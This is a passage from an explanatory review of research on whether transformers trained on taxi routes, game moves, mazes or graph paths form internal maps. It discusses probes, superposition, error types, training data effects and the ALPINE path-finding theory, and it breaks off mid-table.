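The unedited network also wanders, as expected after training on random walks. Its successful rides between points 10 to 25 moves apart were on average 3.72 times as long as the shortest path. Beckmann and colleagues found another direction that affects how soon the taxi commits to its goal. Editing it cut the ratio to 1.26, though a few more rides failed. The network can therefore produce fairly direct routes, even though they were rare in its training data.

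### Thousands of intersections in a small space

In a space of 1,600 dimensions, at most 1,600 directions can be at right angles to one another, so the taxi model's 4,516 intersection directions must overlap. This is *superposition*, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied in very small networks. The taxi model's directions overlap more than they have to. About 244 dimensions account for 90% of the variation among them, and the average angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour is only 48°.

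The overlap makes it easier for other activity to hide the true intersection, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose we score each intersection by how strongly the activations point in its direction, and the true one scores 450, which is typical of a healthy ride. Since the cosine of 48° is about 0.67, the nearest wrong intersection scores about 300 from the overlap alone, which is 150 lower. If the true intersection's score falls to 200, the wrong one scores 134, only 66 lower. Other activity typically adds or subtracts about 50 from each score, so a wrong intersection could then outscore the true one, especially since there are thousands of wrong ones.

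The network tends to represent intersections with the same set of legal turns by similar directions, an arrangement that Beckmann and colleagues call *affordance packing* (an affordance is an action that a place permits). When intersections are grouped by their legal turns, 91.4% are closest to their own group's average, though this figure is slightly inflated because each average includes the intersection being compared. Grouping by legal turns matches the arrangement much better than grouping by location does. As a result, a network that confuses two intersections will often still make a legal turn.

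Two earlier explanations of superposition do not fit the taxi model. *Toy Models of Superposition* found that features which rarely occur together tend to point in opposite directions. A taxi is never at two intersections at once, so the directions for different intersections should point away from each other. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes correlated features whose overlap strengthens the signal. In the taxi model, overlap makes the taxi harder to locate, but training penalises only wrong next tokens, so confusing two places with the same exits adds little to the loss.

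The network leaves most of its 1,600 dimensions nearly unused for this purpose, though, so a lack of room doesn't fully explain its errors. The narrower network that Teoh and colleagues trained on the same walks has 384 dimensions, yet it ranked a wrong intersection first at 0.56% of steps on difficult rides, compared with 1.52% for the large one. The narrower network was trained on about six times as much data. Crowding explains which errors occur once the signal is weak, but more training can evidently make them rarer.

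### What the network learns first

The narrower network that Beckmann and colleagues trained themselves offers a view of how the packing arises. They saved copies of it during 300,000 training updates and ran the same measurements on each:

| Updates | Complete set of legal turns | Compass error | Intersections located at least 90% of the time | Street probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 38.6% | 32.9° | 3.8% | 12.3% |
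| 1,500 | 86.8% | 24.6° | 8.8% | 20.5% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 20.3° | 40.4% | 46.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 19.4° | 71.1% | 59.4% |
| 45,000 | 99.4% | 19.1° | 97.6% | 74.9% |
| 300,000 | 98.8% | 18.3° | 99.6% | 82.6% |

During training, legal turns and compass directions appear in the network first, reliable positions later, and the streets last. The grouping of intersections by legal turns is strongest at around 10,000 updates and then weakens slightly. Beckmann and colleagues infer that the network first groups intersections by their exits and then learns to separate the intersections within each group.

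The table makes the early skills look more useful than they were. The figures for legal turns come from each intersection's average over many visits, which can be right even when most single visits are very noisy. After 1,500 updates, the averages gave the right exits for 87% of intersections, yet only 3.3% of rides between distant points stayed on the streets. The order in which the skills appeared also comes from a single training run.

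### How rides go wrong

Vafa and colleagues drew pairs of origin and destination from the whole city to reconstruct the implied map. Beckmann and colleagues use the same pairs as a *stress test*. The median distance is 32 moves, compared with 9 in the training distribution. In such rides, the taxi may have made 60 moves and still be 20 or more from its goal. Random walks almost never produce this combination, because they end within 100 steps and tend to stay near where they started. The combination accounts for only 5.4% of the positions in the stress test, but for 57.4% of the rides that leave the streets.

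The position signal is weaker under these conditions, partly because of the destination itself. The researchers took 800 partial rides and changed only the destination token, from a nearby place to a distant one. The taxi's position was the same, but the signal for it weakened in 86.5% of cases, and the researchers do not know why.

Of 20,000 rides in their version of the test, 91.5% stayed on the streets. Beckmann and colleagues examined the activations just before each of the 1,681 illegal turns and sorted them as follows:

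| Type | State of the activations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Silent slip | True intersection on top, but the turn is legal at another high-scoring one | 23.9% |
| Fatal slip | Wrong intersection on top, with a direction similar to the true one | 24.7% |
| Full corruption | Wrong intersection on top, with a dissimilar direction | 28.7% |
| Give-up | A signal for ending the ride is active away from the goal | 16.2% |
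| Unlucky draw or unclassified | Illegal turn was very improbable, or no type fits | 6.5% |

In just over half of the cases, the network placed the taxi in the wrong location. The evidence for silent slips is weaker. A case counts as a silent slip if any of about a dozen runners-up permits the illegal turn. A random intersection permits it 32% of the time, so twelve random intersections would include at least one that does about 99% of the time. The strongest runner-up alone permits the turn in 55% of cases, which is better evidence.

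An intervention supports the general account. When the researchers shifted healthy activations towards a wrong intersection, up to 48% of the next turns became illegal, and all of those turns were legal at that intersection. Random shifts of the same strength made 12% of the next turns illegal.

Most slips don't take a ride off the streets. Slips occur at 1.52% of steps, so a ride of 66 moves would contain one on average, but fewer than one ride in ten leaves the streets. This is partly because neighbouring directions have similar exits, but more because the network recovers. After about two thirds of slips, it ranked the right intersection first again within five moves.

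Some failed rides contain no illegal turn. Of 3,000 rides with goals 28 to 45 moves away, 2,411 stopped at the goal, 206 made an illegal turn, and 383 stopped elsewhere or continued to the limit. Those 383 had a median length of 99 moves. The network has a signal for being at the goal, which was active at the end of only 13% of them, so the network had rarely mistaken another place for the goal. It had probably learned that rides end by about the hundredth move, as all those in its training data do.

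### Detours and compression

The same weaknesses appear in the tests of Vafa and colleagues. With an adversarial detour at 75% of steps, 63.6% of 10,000 rides succeeded, 25.6% made an illegal turn and 10.7% stopped in the wrong place. In the original test, on far fewer rides, 51% succeeded. A single forced turn did not weaken the position signal more than one of the network's own turns. Repeated forcing caused the harm by keeping taxis far from their goals late in the ride and making their routes very unlike the training routes. In almost half of the illegal turns, the activations indicated an intersection quite unlike the true one.

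In the compression test, the network still had the taxi in the right place when the two routes ended. To find out what happens next, Beckmann and colleagues took 60 pairs of 12-move routes and changed nothing but the destination:

| Moves to the goal | Illegal turns per 1,000 moves | Compression score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.06 | 0.983 |
| 12–20 | 0.11 | 0.933 |
| 31–45 | 1.18 | 0.700 |
| 46–60 | 4.45 | 0.400 |
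| 61–99 | 9.18 | 0.167 |

In the last row, the typical continuation was 85 moves long. At 9.18 illegal turns per thousand, more than half of such continuations would contain at least one illegal turn. The test samples thirty continuations for each pair, so a low score is almost guaranteed, whatever the network represents at the start.

This is a strong argument against reading the overall score of 0.5 as a failure to detect that two routes end in the same place. It does not show that slips cause all the disagreement, because longer continuations also give a legal but unusual turn more chances to fall below the 1% threshold after one of the two routes. A good score can also mislead. Very early in training, the narrower network scored 0.404 while only 1.8% of its stress rides stayed on the streets, because it produced the same wrong continuations after both routes.

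### What the repair leaves unexplained

If lost positions cause the failures, supplying the right position should prevent them. Beckmann and colleagues added the true intersection's direction at layer 11 after every move and repeated all three tests:

| Test | Unedited | With the true position reinforced | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress rides that stay on the streets | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
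| Detour rides that reach the goal | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The improvement on the stress test is impressive for such a simple edit. The improvement would be hard to explain if the network had the streets badly wrong, because a correct position on a bad map would still lead to illegal turns. But most of the shortfall on the other two tests remains.

Wrong stops account for some of the failures that remain after the repair. They made up nearly a third of the failures in the larger detour experiment, and a better position signal would not necessarily prevent them. But even if every ride the repair fixed would otherwise have made an illegal turn, it fixed only about a third of such rides. The repair may be too weak, since it strengthens the right signal at one layer and leaves the competing activity in place. Give-up cases also involve unusually large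 activations outside the part that encodes position. Reducing these activations lowered the probability of an illegal turn by 15 percentage points more than random edits did, while removing the signal for ending the ride hardly changed that probability.

Errors in the map could also contribute. The street probe fails on about one turn in ten at new intersections. The probe must cause some of those failures, but errors in the network may cause others, and the repair experiment cannot separate the two. The researchers supplied the true positions by following each ride on the real street plan, so the experiment shows that the network can use a correct position, but not that it already had one.

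### Does a misread map count?

Neither the random-walk model nor its repaired version meets the 2024 definition of recovery. Vafa and colleagues judge recovery by behaviour alone, so an illegal turn counts against a model whether it comes from a missing street or a mistake about the taxi's position. The internal definition of Li and colleagues is easier to satisfy, because a simple function of the activations gives the taxi's position, even on most steps of the stress test.

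Vafa and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply by early December 2026. They could fairly answer that their tests served their purpose by correctly predicting that the network would be unreliable on unfamiliar rides. Even a good map is of little use to a passenger if the network misreads it after sixty turns. But the new evidence undermines the inference from unreliable outputs to an incoherent map, at least for this network, because lost positions could also have produced the flyovers.

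A defender could also point to chess, where Balogh and Jelasity decoded the board from their models' activations but found little sign that most of the models used it. The changes to the activations that would alter the decoded board were almost at right angles to those that would alter the next move. When they attacked a model trained on ten million random games by trying to mislead the decoder, only 14% of the resulting illegal moves were legal on the decoded board, so most of those errors did not come from a misread position.

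That is a good reason not to generalise from the taxi model, but a weaker reason to doubt the taxi result itself, since edits to the position do change the next turn. Balogh and Jelasity also used a different method. They used probes on the last layer, whereas position edits in the taxi model worked best at layer 11 of 48, and worked much less well with probe directions. Chess models might give different results if they were tested the way the taxi model was.

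The effect of the destination on the position signal is harder for Beckmann and colleagues to dismiss. A taxi's position does not depend on its destination, so a well-organised map would represent the two separately. In this network, the current position is harder to read when the destination is far away, and that contributes to the errors. Whether this is a fault in the map or in how the network uses it is partly a matter of definition.

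In the experiments, the network uses its streets to update the taxi's position one move at a time, and it chooses among the legal turns mainly by compass. Neither task requires it to chain streets together ahead of the taxi, as a search would. A transition table with a good tracker could do the updating, but the compass needs more because it has to relate the taxi's position to a goal that may be thirty moves away. The network is probably best described as having a street list and a rough layout of the city, which is more than a transition table but less than a map with search. A useful next experiment would be to remove one street from the network's representation and see whether the taxi changes its route before it reaches the gap.

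## Which routes must a model see to learn a map?

The street list and rough layout described above come from the taxi model trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues ran the same measurements on the two models trained on efficient routes, which scored far lower for both intersections and streets. Efficient routes reveal less of a city, which could explain the gap. But the three models also differ in size and in how much data they processed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the routes.

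### What efficient routes leave out

Suppose a taxi is at B in the six-junction town (A, B and C above D, E and F), bound for F. It can legally go west, east or south. Random walks show all three moves, but shortest paths show only east and south. Next-token training on shortest paths therefore lowers the probability of West, which is legal but wasteful, just as it lowers the probability of North, where there is no street. Balogh and Jelasity similarly argue that training a chess model on good games gives it no way to distinguish illegal moves from bad ones. In the article from MIT, Vafa adds that games by random Othello players show the full set of possible moves, including the bad ones champions would avoid.

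The street from B to A does appear in the shortest-path data, on trips to A, so a network that pooled what it learned across destinations could recover it. Other streets may never appear, because a street can be in shortest-path data only if it is a shortest way between its ends. If the road between D and E winds so much that going round by A and B is shorter, no shortest route to any destination will use it.

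Shortest paths also make it less important to keep track of the taxi. If every training route from A to F goes East, East, South, the network can work out the taxi's location from the origin, the destination and the number of turns so far, without using which turns it took. After two random steps from A, the taxi may be at A, C or E, and only the turns distinguish them. A network that had never needed to use the turns would lose track of the taxi's location after a detour, which fits the collapse of the shortest-path model after a single forced turn. Vafa and colleagues made the noisy dataset partly because of a similar worry that one fixed route per pair might limit what a model learns.

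### The three taxi models compared

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections located at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Streets recovered by the probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Complete set of legal turns | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Error when steered by the goal compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
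| Stress rides that stay on the streets | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% |

Beckmann and colleagues located taxis on new rides of the kind each model was trained on, so unfamiliar routes do not explain the first row. The rows for legal turns and streets are harder to interpret. A legal turn counted only if the model gave it a probability above 3%, so a rare turn may count as missing, as in the distinction test. The street probe has to read the taxi's position before it can predict where a turn leads. Similar probes trained to read only the current position were right at new intersections 50.3% of the time for the shortest-path model, 33.2% for the noisy-path model and over 99% for the random-walk model. The low street scores therefore partly reflect unclear positions, and we can't tell how many streets are really missing.

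The goal compass works in all three models. The models trained on efficient routes followed the chosen direction to within about 25°, compared with the 90° error expected by chance. This makes sense because efficient routes contain a lot of information about the goal's direction. On a street plan as regular as Manhattan's, a compass and a good memory for common trips could probably produce most of these models' routes.

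The 12.7% reported by Beckmann and colleagues is a share of intersections. In the same model, Vafa and colleagues' probe located the taxi 91% of the time, but that is a share of visits, so both figures can be correct. Suppose there are 100 visits, 91 to one busy intersection and one to each of nine quiet ones. A method that is right only at the busy intersection is right for 91% of visits but only 10% of intersections.

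In a separate experiment, Beckmann and colleagues compared two ways of reading the taxi's position from the shortest-path model. A trained probe was right 92.3% of the time, close to the 2024 result, while choosing the nearest average pattern was right only 53.9% of the time. A probe can learn to pick out a faint signal that the averages miss. Yet when the researchers used the probe's directions to teleport the taxi, the next move changed as intended in 20.5% of scenes, compared with 35.5% for directions from the averages and 2.5% with no edit. So the shortest-path model contains the taxi's position, but neither method found a form of it that reliably controls the next move.

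### Different routes or more data?

The shortest-path model is much smaller than the random-walk model and was trained on far less data, so we would learn little about the effect of the routes by comparing only these two.

Size is the easier difference to rule out. The noisy-path model is as large as the random-walk model but did nearly as badly as the smaller shortest-path model. Teoh and colleagues' narrower random-walk network still located 99.7% of intersections reliably, with 48 layers of width 384. The number of weights in a transformer's layers grows with the number of layers and the square of their width, so this network has about 85 million weights in its layers, the same as the shortest-path model with its 12 layers of width 768.

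To separate the routes from the amount of data, we can use the copies that Beckmann and colleagues saved while training their own narrow network on random walks. Each update covered 256 sequences of 256 tokens, or about 65,500 tokens, which lets us line the copies up with the other models:

| Training routes | Tokens processed | Intersections located at least 90% of the time | Street probe |
|---|---|---|---|
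| Shortest paths | 0.12 billion per pass | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Random walks, 1,500 updates | 0.10 billion | 8.8% | 20.5% |
| Random walks, 3,000 updates | 0.20 billion | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 8.4 billion | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks, 110,000 updates | 7.2 billion | 99.1% | 79.3% |

After training on a similar number of tokens, the random-walk model was no better than the shortest-path model, so the shortest-path model's low scores could be largely due to too little data. The comparison is rough because Vafa and colleagues trained the shortest-path model until it began to overfit, presumably over several passes through the data.

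That explanation does not fit the noisy-path model, which was trained for five passes over 1.7 billion tokens and so processed more tokens than the large random-walk model. Repeated data helps less than new data, but the narrow network had already located 95.1% of intersections reliably after 30,000 updates, or about 2 billion tokens. The noisy-path model saw roughly the same amount of distinct data and reached 17.1%. This is the best evidence from the taxi models that the kind of route matters. It also suggests that adding some variety to efficient routes is not enough for a model to learn the map.

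One remaining confound is that both efficient datasets use the endpoints of real taxi trips, which favour busy parts of the city, while the random walks start anywhere with equal probability. A model therefore has fewer chances to learn a clear representation of intersections that taxis seldom pass, and these count as much in the indicators as busy ones. Training a model on shortest paths between endpoints chosen with equal probability would show how much this matters, but neither team did so.

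### Random walks and shortest paths on small grids

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training on four-by-four grids of places. Each place has an arbitrary two-letter name, and a route alternates between names and directions, such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". The names change with every grid, so a network cannot memorise them in its weights. It has to learn how grids work in general and use the route in its prompt to work out where each name belongs. All the networks use the smallest GPT-2 design, with 124 million parameters, and each training set covers a million grids.

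The *foraging model* learned to predict every step of 120-step random walks. The first *shortest-path model* received a walk that visited all 16 places exactly once, followed by a start and a goal, and learned to write a shortest path between them. Baumgartner and colleagues applied the training loss only to that path, so this model was never trained to predict the walk. They then made a *hybrid* by training the shortest-path model further on the same task, but with random walks of 10 to 50 steps instead of walks that visited each place once.

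The foraging model generalized well. On five-by-five grids, which were not in its training data, 98.3% of its predicted steps were correct. The shortest-path model was perfect on its own task, but it got only 3.6% of straight paths across the larger grid right, and none when the walk in the prompt was longer or shorter than in training. The hybrid was more flexible than the shortest-path model. Its accuracy stayed above 97% for walks of 10 to 50 steps, and it solved 78% of the straight paths, but only 28.6% of paths longer than any in its training.

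A linear probe could read a place's coordinates from the foraging model increasingly well from layer to layer, reaching R² = 0.93 at layer 8 of 12. The directions for the two axes were nearly perpendicular. In the last layers, places with the same available moves clustered together, much like the affordance packing in the taxi model. The shortest-path model had no such layout and represented places in the top half of the grid almost identically to their mirror images in the bottom half.

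Baumgartner and colleagues tested whether the networks used these representations by setting the activations at all earlier direction tokens to zero from a chosen layer onwards. If a network has already combined the directions into positions by that layer, it no longer needs those activations. They tested the foraging model on loops, such as north, west, south and east, after which it has to name the starting place. For loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero when the edit began in the early layers and 100% when it began at layer 8 or later. For two-step loops, accuracy recovered by layer 2, because some attention heads in layer 1 look up the place the walk has just left.

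In the shortest-path model, accuracy recovered only gradually as the edit moved to later layers, and the model depended on the direction tokens throughout. Baumgartner and colleagues infer that it keeps adding up the directions along the route and never forms a stable map, which they call a *path-dependent* algorithm. The hybrid depended on the directions in the same way, although random walks had made its representations more grid-like and its behaviour more flexible.

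The contrast does not isolate the effect of random walks. Only the foraging model had to predict the walk, and that alone might explain why only it organised the walk into a map. The hybrid had plenty of random walks in its prompts but kept the old algorithm, perhaps because the loss still excluded those walks, or because the hybrid started from an already trained network and used a tenth of the original learning rate. The intervention also tested different tasks, since naming the end of a loop requires only a position, while writing a shortest path requires a series of new directions. A network trained from scratch to predict random walks and then write shortest paths would help separate these explanations.

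### Othello and chess

Othello allows a similar comparison between random and purposeful sequences. Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to the two Othello networks from *Emergent World Representations*, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games of random legal moves. The synthetic model scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall, while the championship model scored 0.00 and 0.27. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the models' own moves, 97% of the synthetic model's games remained valid, compared with 5% of the championship model's.

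However, the models were also trained on different amounts of data. The synthetic model had 20 million training games, and the championship model had about 112,000. The championship model still learned something about the board. Nonlinear probes misclassified 9.4% of its squares at the best layer, compared with 1.7% for the synthetic model and about 25% for an untrained network.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on equal numbers of championship and synthetic Othello games. With 20,000 games and no earlier training on text, all seven chose illegal moves less often after training on championship games (4.8% to 17.7% of the time) than after training on synthetic games (23.7% to 37.8%). Their error rates fell below 0.1% only with the full synthetic dataset.

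This result shows that the original synthetic model's success depended heavily on its 20 million games. It doesn't show that models learn the board better from champions' games, because each model was tested on games like those it had learned from, and championship games follow familiar patterns that make a legal move easier to guess. Running the compression and distinction tests on models trained on equal numbers of games would be more informative, but the published comparisons do not include that.

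Balogh and Jelasity's chess results suggest that training on random games is not always better. The next-token model trained on 500,000 random games made an illegal move against a randomly moving opponent in 95% of games, compared with 82% for the one trained on 500,000 high-quality human games. Among the larger models, the strongest attack succeeded in 97% of games against a model trained on 10 million random games, but in fewer than 40% against one trained on 16 million human games.

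Much of the human-trained model's apparent strength came from familiar positions. When Balogh and Jelasity started games with 60 random moves, the attack succeeded in 86% of them. That is still lower than 97%, but their test counts only the model's top choice. A model trained on purposeful play concentrates its probability on a few moves, so its top choice may be legal even if it represents the other options badly. It may also checkmate a weak opponent early, which leaves it fewer chances to make a mistake. More data helped both kinds of model.

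### Mazes with the layout in the prompt

Transformers trained on shortest paths through mazes still form maps, which seems to contradict the taxi results. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) gave their models a new maze in each prompt. The prompt lists the maze's connections in random order, then the start and the target, and the model has to write the shortest path.

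One network, "jirpy", was trained on mazes with forks and dead ends. Just before it wrote the first step, linear probes at layer 2 could reconstruct nearly the whole maze from the activations at a single token. The other, "hallway", was trained on mazes without forks, where there is only one way forward after the first step. Probes did not find a clear representation of the maze in its activations. Some of its attention heads looked up the places adjacent to the current one, in effect consulting a transition table in the prompt.

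On mazes with forks, jirpy wrote an exactly correct path 82.4% of the time, compared with 24.2% for hallway. Hallway still ended at the target in 94.5% of cases, often by going through walls. In *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, a poster on the same work, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues conclude that world models do not form in networks that only need to follow paths. That conclusion is too strong for a comparison of two networks that also differ in other ways. Jirpy has eight times as many parameters, learned from more varied mazes, and was trained with a loss that covered only the path, while hallway's covered the whole prompt. The researchers also found that linear probes could not recover the maze from some other networks that solved mazes well, although they could from the very best.

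The 2023 probes did not show that the networks used their maps. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, looked for such use in two new networks that solved 96.6% and 94.3% of their mazes. They trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features whose meanings are not chosen in advance. Some features corresponded to single connections in the maze. Switching on the feature for a connection that did not exist could make the network route its path through the wall there.

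Adding connections worked better than removing them. In one network, adding a connection changed the path as intended in only 35% of cases. Removing one always failed because that network could not handle prompts with more connections than it had seen in training. These networks do use a map, but attempts to edit it often fail.

The maze and taxi results do not really conflict, because shortest paths play different roles in the two tasks. A taxi model can learn the streets only from its training routes, so it misses anything those routes omit. A maze model gets every connection in its prompt, including those that lead to dead ends, and the shortest path only shows which connections to follow. A taxi model could also rely on stored answers for its one city, but these won't work for a maze model because the layout changes each time. At a fork, the maze model needs information about where the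 branches lead.

The grids of Baumgartner and colleagues are a harder case, since their shortest-path models also had the whole layout in the prompt and were trained to plan, yet apparently formed no stable map. This is probably because the grids have no walls. A model can get from one place to another by adding up the directions between them in the walk and heading that way, because every such move is legal. If the grids had walls that changed from one grid to the next, this method would often lead into a wall, so the same training might well produce a map of the connections.

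## How does a model trained on routes choose the next step towards a goal?

Most junctions offer several legal turns, so a list of streets does not determine a route. The random-walk taxi model chooses a turn mainly with its goal compass, which only works if the places are laid out in space. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studied graphs with no compass directions, using place tokens, and derived mathematically what next-token training stores in a very simple transformer.

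### Neighbours that can reach the goal

Each training sequence gives a source, a target and a path between them. The edges run one way, so a wrong step may lead to a node from which no path reaches the target. An ideal method needs two tables to avoid this. The *adjacency matrix* A has a 1 in row i, column k if an edge runs from i to k. The *reachability matrix* R has a 1 in row t, column k if some path leads from k to t. At node i, with target t, the method finds every k for which A(i,k) = 1 and R(t,k) = 1, steps to one at random, and repeats until it reaches t.

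This method never steps to a junction from which the goal can't be reached, but it can take a very long route. In the six-junction town, where all streets run both ways, you can get from any junction to any other, so R excludes no steps and the method is a random walk. Wang and colleagues count any valid path as a success, however long.

They prove that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can carry out this method on any graph, with an arbitrarily small chance of failure, if its vectors have slightly more dimensions than the graph has nodes. The proof sets the weights by hand. The attention head reads only the target token and retrieves that node's row of R. The feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each token's vector separately, retrieves the current node's row of A. The network multiplies both rows by a large number c and adds them, so a node with a 1 in both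 rows scores 2c, while any other node scores at most c + 1. The transformer's last step exponentiates the scores to turn them into probabilities, so for large c nearly all the probability goes to the correct nodes.

### What training puts into the two tables

To find out whether training would produce such weights, Wang and colleagues simplified the network further. They fixed its attention on the target and left only two matrices to learn, called M and V here. At node i with target j, the score of a possible next node k is M(i,k) + V(j,k), and its probability is

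p(k | i, j) = exp(M(i,k) + V(j,k)) / Σₗ exp(M(i,l) + V(j,l)).

Let N(i,j,k) be the number of times that a training route bound for j steps from i to k, and N(i,j) the total over all k. The training loss is −Σ N(i,j,k) log p(k | i, j), and its derivative with respect to one entry of M is

∂loss/∂M(i,k) = Σⱼ N(i,j) p(k | i, j) − Σⱼ N(i,j,k).

The first sum is how often the network is expected to step from i to k on the training routes, and the second is how often the routes actually do. Training lowers a weight when this derivative is positive and raises the weight when the derivative is negative. If the routes visit i but never go on to k, the second sum is zero and the derivative is always positive, so M(i,k) keeps falling. If they sometimes go on to k, the derivative becomes negative once M(i,k) is low enough, so M(i,k) stops falling. Training therefore produces an M that separates the edges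 seen in training from all other pairs.

The derivative for V(j,k) is the same except that it sums over current nodes instead of targets. V(j,k) keeps falling unless k was the next node on some route to j, and neither derivative combines two routes. So V learns only *observed reachability*, which holds if k appeared after the starting node on a training route to j. The starting node doesn't count because it is never a next step.

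### Two routes that the model cannot join

Take five places joined by one-way streets:

```
P --> Q --> R --> S
|
v
T
```

The training routes are P–Q, P–T and Q–R–S, and the model has to get from P to S. Joining the first and third routes gives a solution, P–Q–R–S. But in training, only Q and T follow P, and only R and S come next on a route to S, so no node has support from both tables.

The scores after one training update show the result. If all weights start at zero, each of the five nodes has a probability of 0.2. The routes leave P twice, so the expected number of steps from P to each node is 0.4. The same figure applies to the two steps on the route to S. With a learning rate of 1, each weight changes by the actual count minus 0.4:

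| Next node | M, from P | V, towards S | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q (correct) | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| T (dead end) | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| R (no street from P) | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| S (no street from P) | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| P (no move) | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

The correct next node, Q, ties with a dead end and two nodes that can't be reached in one step. These routes happen to be symmetrical between the two tables, so the tie lasts however long training continues, and Q can never get more than a quarter of the probability. Yet the model can go from P to Q and from Q to S.

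Wang and colleagues use a trip's *degree* to measure how much the model must join different training routes to complete it. The degree is 0 if a training route to the target passed through the source, and 1 if one passed only through a neighbour of the source. For a trip of degree 1, the model can take one street from another route to reach that neighbour, then follow the familiar route to the target. The trip from P to S has degree 2, because training routes to S passed through R, a neighbour of one of P's neighbours, but not through P or any of its neighbours.

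### Does the failure occur in ordinary transformers?

Wang and colleagues then trained standard transformers on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes. The models had one to six layers, one to six attention heads and 120-dimensional vectors. Accuracy fell as the graphs grew. Extra heads made little difference, and extra layers helped slightly at most.

In the one-layer, one-head networks for 100 and 200 nodes, almost all the attention was on the target, as the simplified model assumes. For 100 nodes, the part of the output that depends on the current node matched the real edges very closely. The match was less sharp for larger graphs, which have more nodes than the vectors have dimensions. In the part that depends on the target, true connections that no training route contained had almost the same weights as nonexistent connections. In most cases, the networks were also much less accurate on trips of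 degree 2 or more, even with six layers and six heads.

The same theory helps to interpret Wang and colleagues' test on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about restacking coloured blocks. They treated the 73 possible arrangements of four blocks as the nodes of a graph. Transformers found valid paths between nearly all held-out pairs, but none of those pairs had degree 2 or more, so this success is no evidence that transformers can join routes.

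Wang and colleagues blame the failure on next-token training itself, arguing that learning a connection absent from the data would raise the training loss. This is true of the simplified model, where raising V(S,Q) would make Q more probable everywhere on the way to S, including at Q and R, where the training route shows that it is wrong. But a network that could join the routes by raising the probability of Q only at P, when bound for S, would have the same training loss, because no training route covers that case. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) changes the objective to predicting several tokens at once, and *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) changes it to reinforcement learning.

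### Vectors that reflect distance

*Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers* (Khona, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) reports that small transformers do join pieces of different routes under ordinary next-token training. The graphs had 200 nodes and no cycles, and the training data included every edge as a one-step path. In one experiment, the nodes formed ten layers, with edges only from each layer to the next. Training paths spanned fewer than a set number of layers, and the nodes in each test pair were at least that many layers apart, so every test pair had degree 2 or more by the measure in *ALPINE*.

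The task was to say whether a path existed. Networks that first wrote out a path did better than networks that answered directly, and the gap was widest when the training paths were shortest. This is evidence for joining, although the score measures only whether the yes-or-no answers were correct, not whether the written paths were valid.

To find the mechanism, Khona and colleagues reduced the transformer to a single attention layer. This layer attended to the goal and the current node, which suggested a procedure for choosing the next step. The procedure adds a vector for the goal to a vector for the current node, then picks the node whose vector has the largest inner product with the sum. It solved 99.8% of 500 held-out pairs, compared with 99.6% for the network, and more than three quarters of their paths were identical.

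The inner product with a sum is the sum of two inner products. The score therefore has one part for the current node and one for the goal, just as in *ALPINE*. Khona and colleagues explain this form with Bayes' rule. For a current node c, goal g and next node n,

log P(n | c, g) = log P(n | c) + log P(g | n, c) + a constant.

The first term covers which steps are possible from c. The second measures how likely a route through n is to end at g, and it depends only on n and g if the rest of the route doesn't depend on c. Adding the two scores is therefore a good way to find a path, but the second score is hard to get right for pairs of n and g that don't appear in any training route.

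In the simplified *ALPINE* model, every pair has its own weight, so a route to one goal adds nothing to the scores for another. In Khona and colleagues' network, the nodes had to share dimensions. The network fairly abruptly began to solve all held-out pairs once its vectors had about 20 dimensions, far too few to store 200 nodes independently. Nodes that lead to similar places probably end up with similar vectors, which can give an unseen pair a sensible score. Consistent with this, the goal part of the score was higher for nodes closer to the goal.

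I would not treat this as a full reconciliation, though, so the conflict between the two results remains partly open.

Wang and colleagues' networks for the larger graphs also had fewer dimensions than nodes, but still failed on trips of high degree. Khona and colleagues did not sort the 500 pairs by degree. Many of the pairs probably lay along a longer training path, so the 99.8% may include few trips that required joining paths.

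The distance scores do explain why the network's paths were shorter on average than its training paths, which Khona and colleagues drew at random from all the possible ones. If the goal part of the score falls steadily with distance, the best-scoring neighbour is the one closest to the goal. In the six-junction town, choosing that neighbour at each step would give the same routes as searching the map.

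### Shortest paths in a graph from the prompt

*Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) found a similar method in transformers that receive a new graph in every prompt. The prompt lists the edges of a graph with 3 to 10 nodes, then a source and a target, and the transformer has to write a shortest path between them. The researchers shuffled the node names and the order of the edges, and tested only on graphs absent from training. One-layer transformers could not learn the task, but a two-layer transformer reached 99.42% accuracy.

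After the first layer, the network has a vector for each edge. The distances between these vectors closely resemble those in a *spectral embedding*, a standard way of giving coordinates to the parts of a graph. This one starts from the *line graph*, which treats each street as a node and links two streets if they meet at a junction. Its normalised Laplacian is a matrix with 1 on the diagonal, −1/√(dᵢdⱼ) wherever streets i and j meet, and 0 elsewhere, where dᵢ is the number of streets that street i meets. The eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues change slowly from one street to the next, so their entries can serve as coordinates. For the six-junction town, the first two are:

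| Street | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
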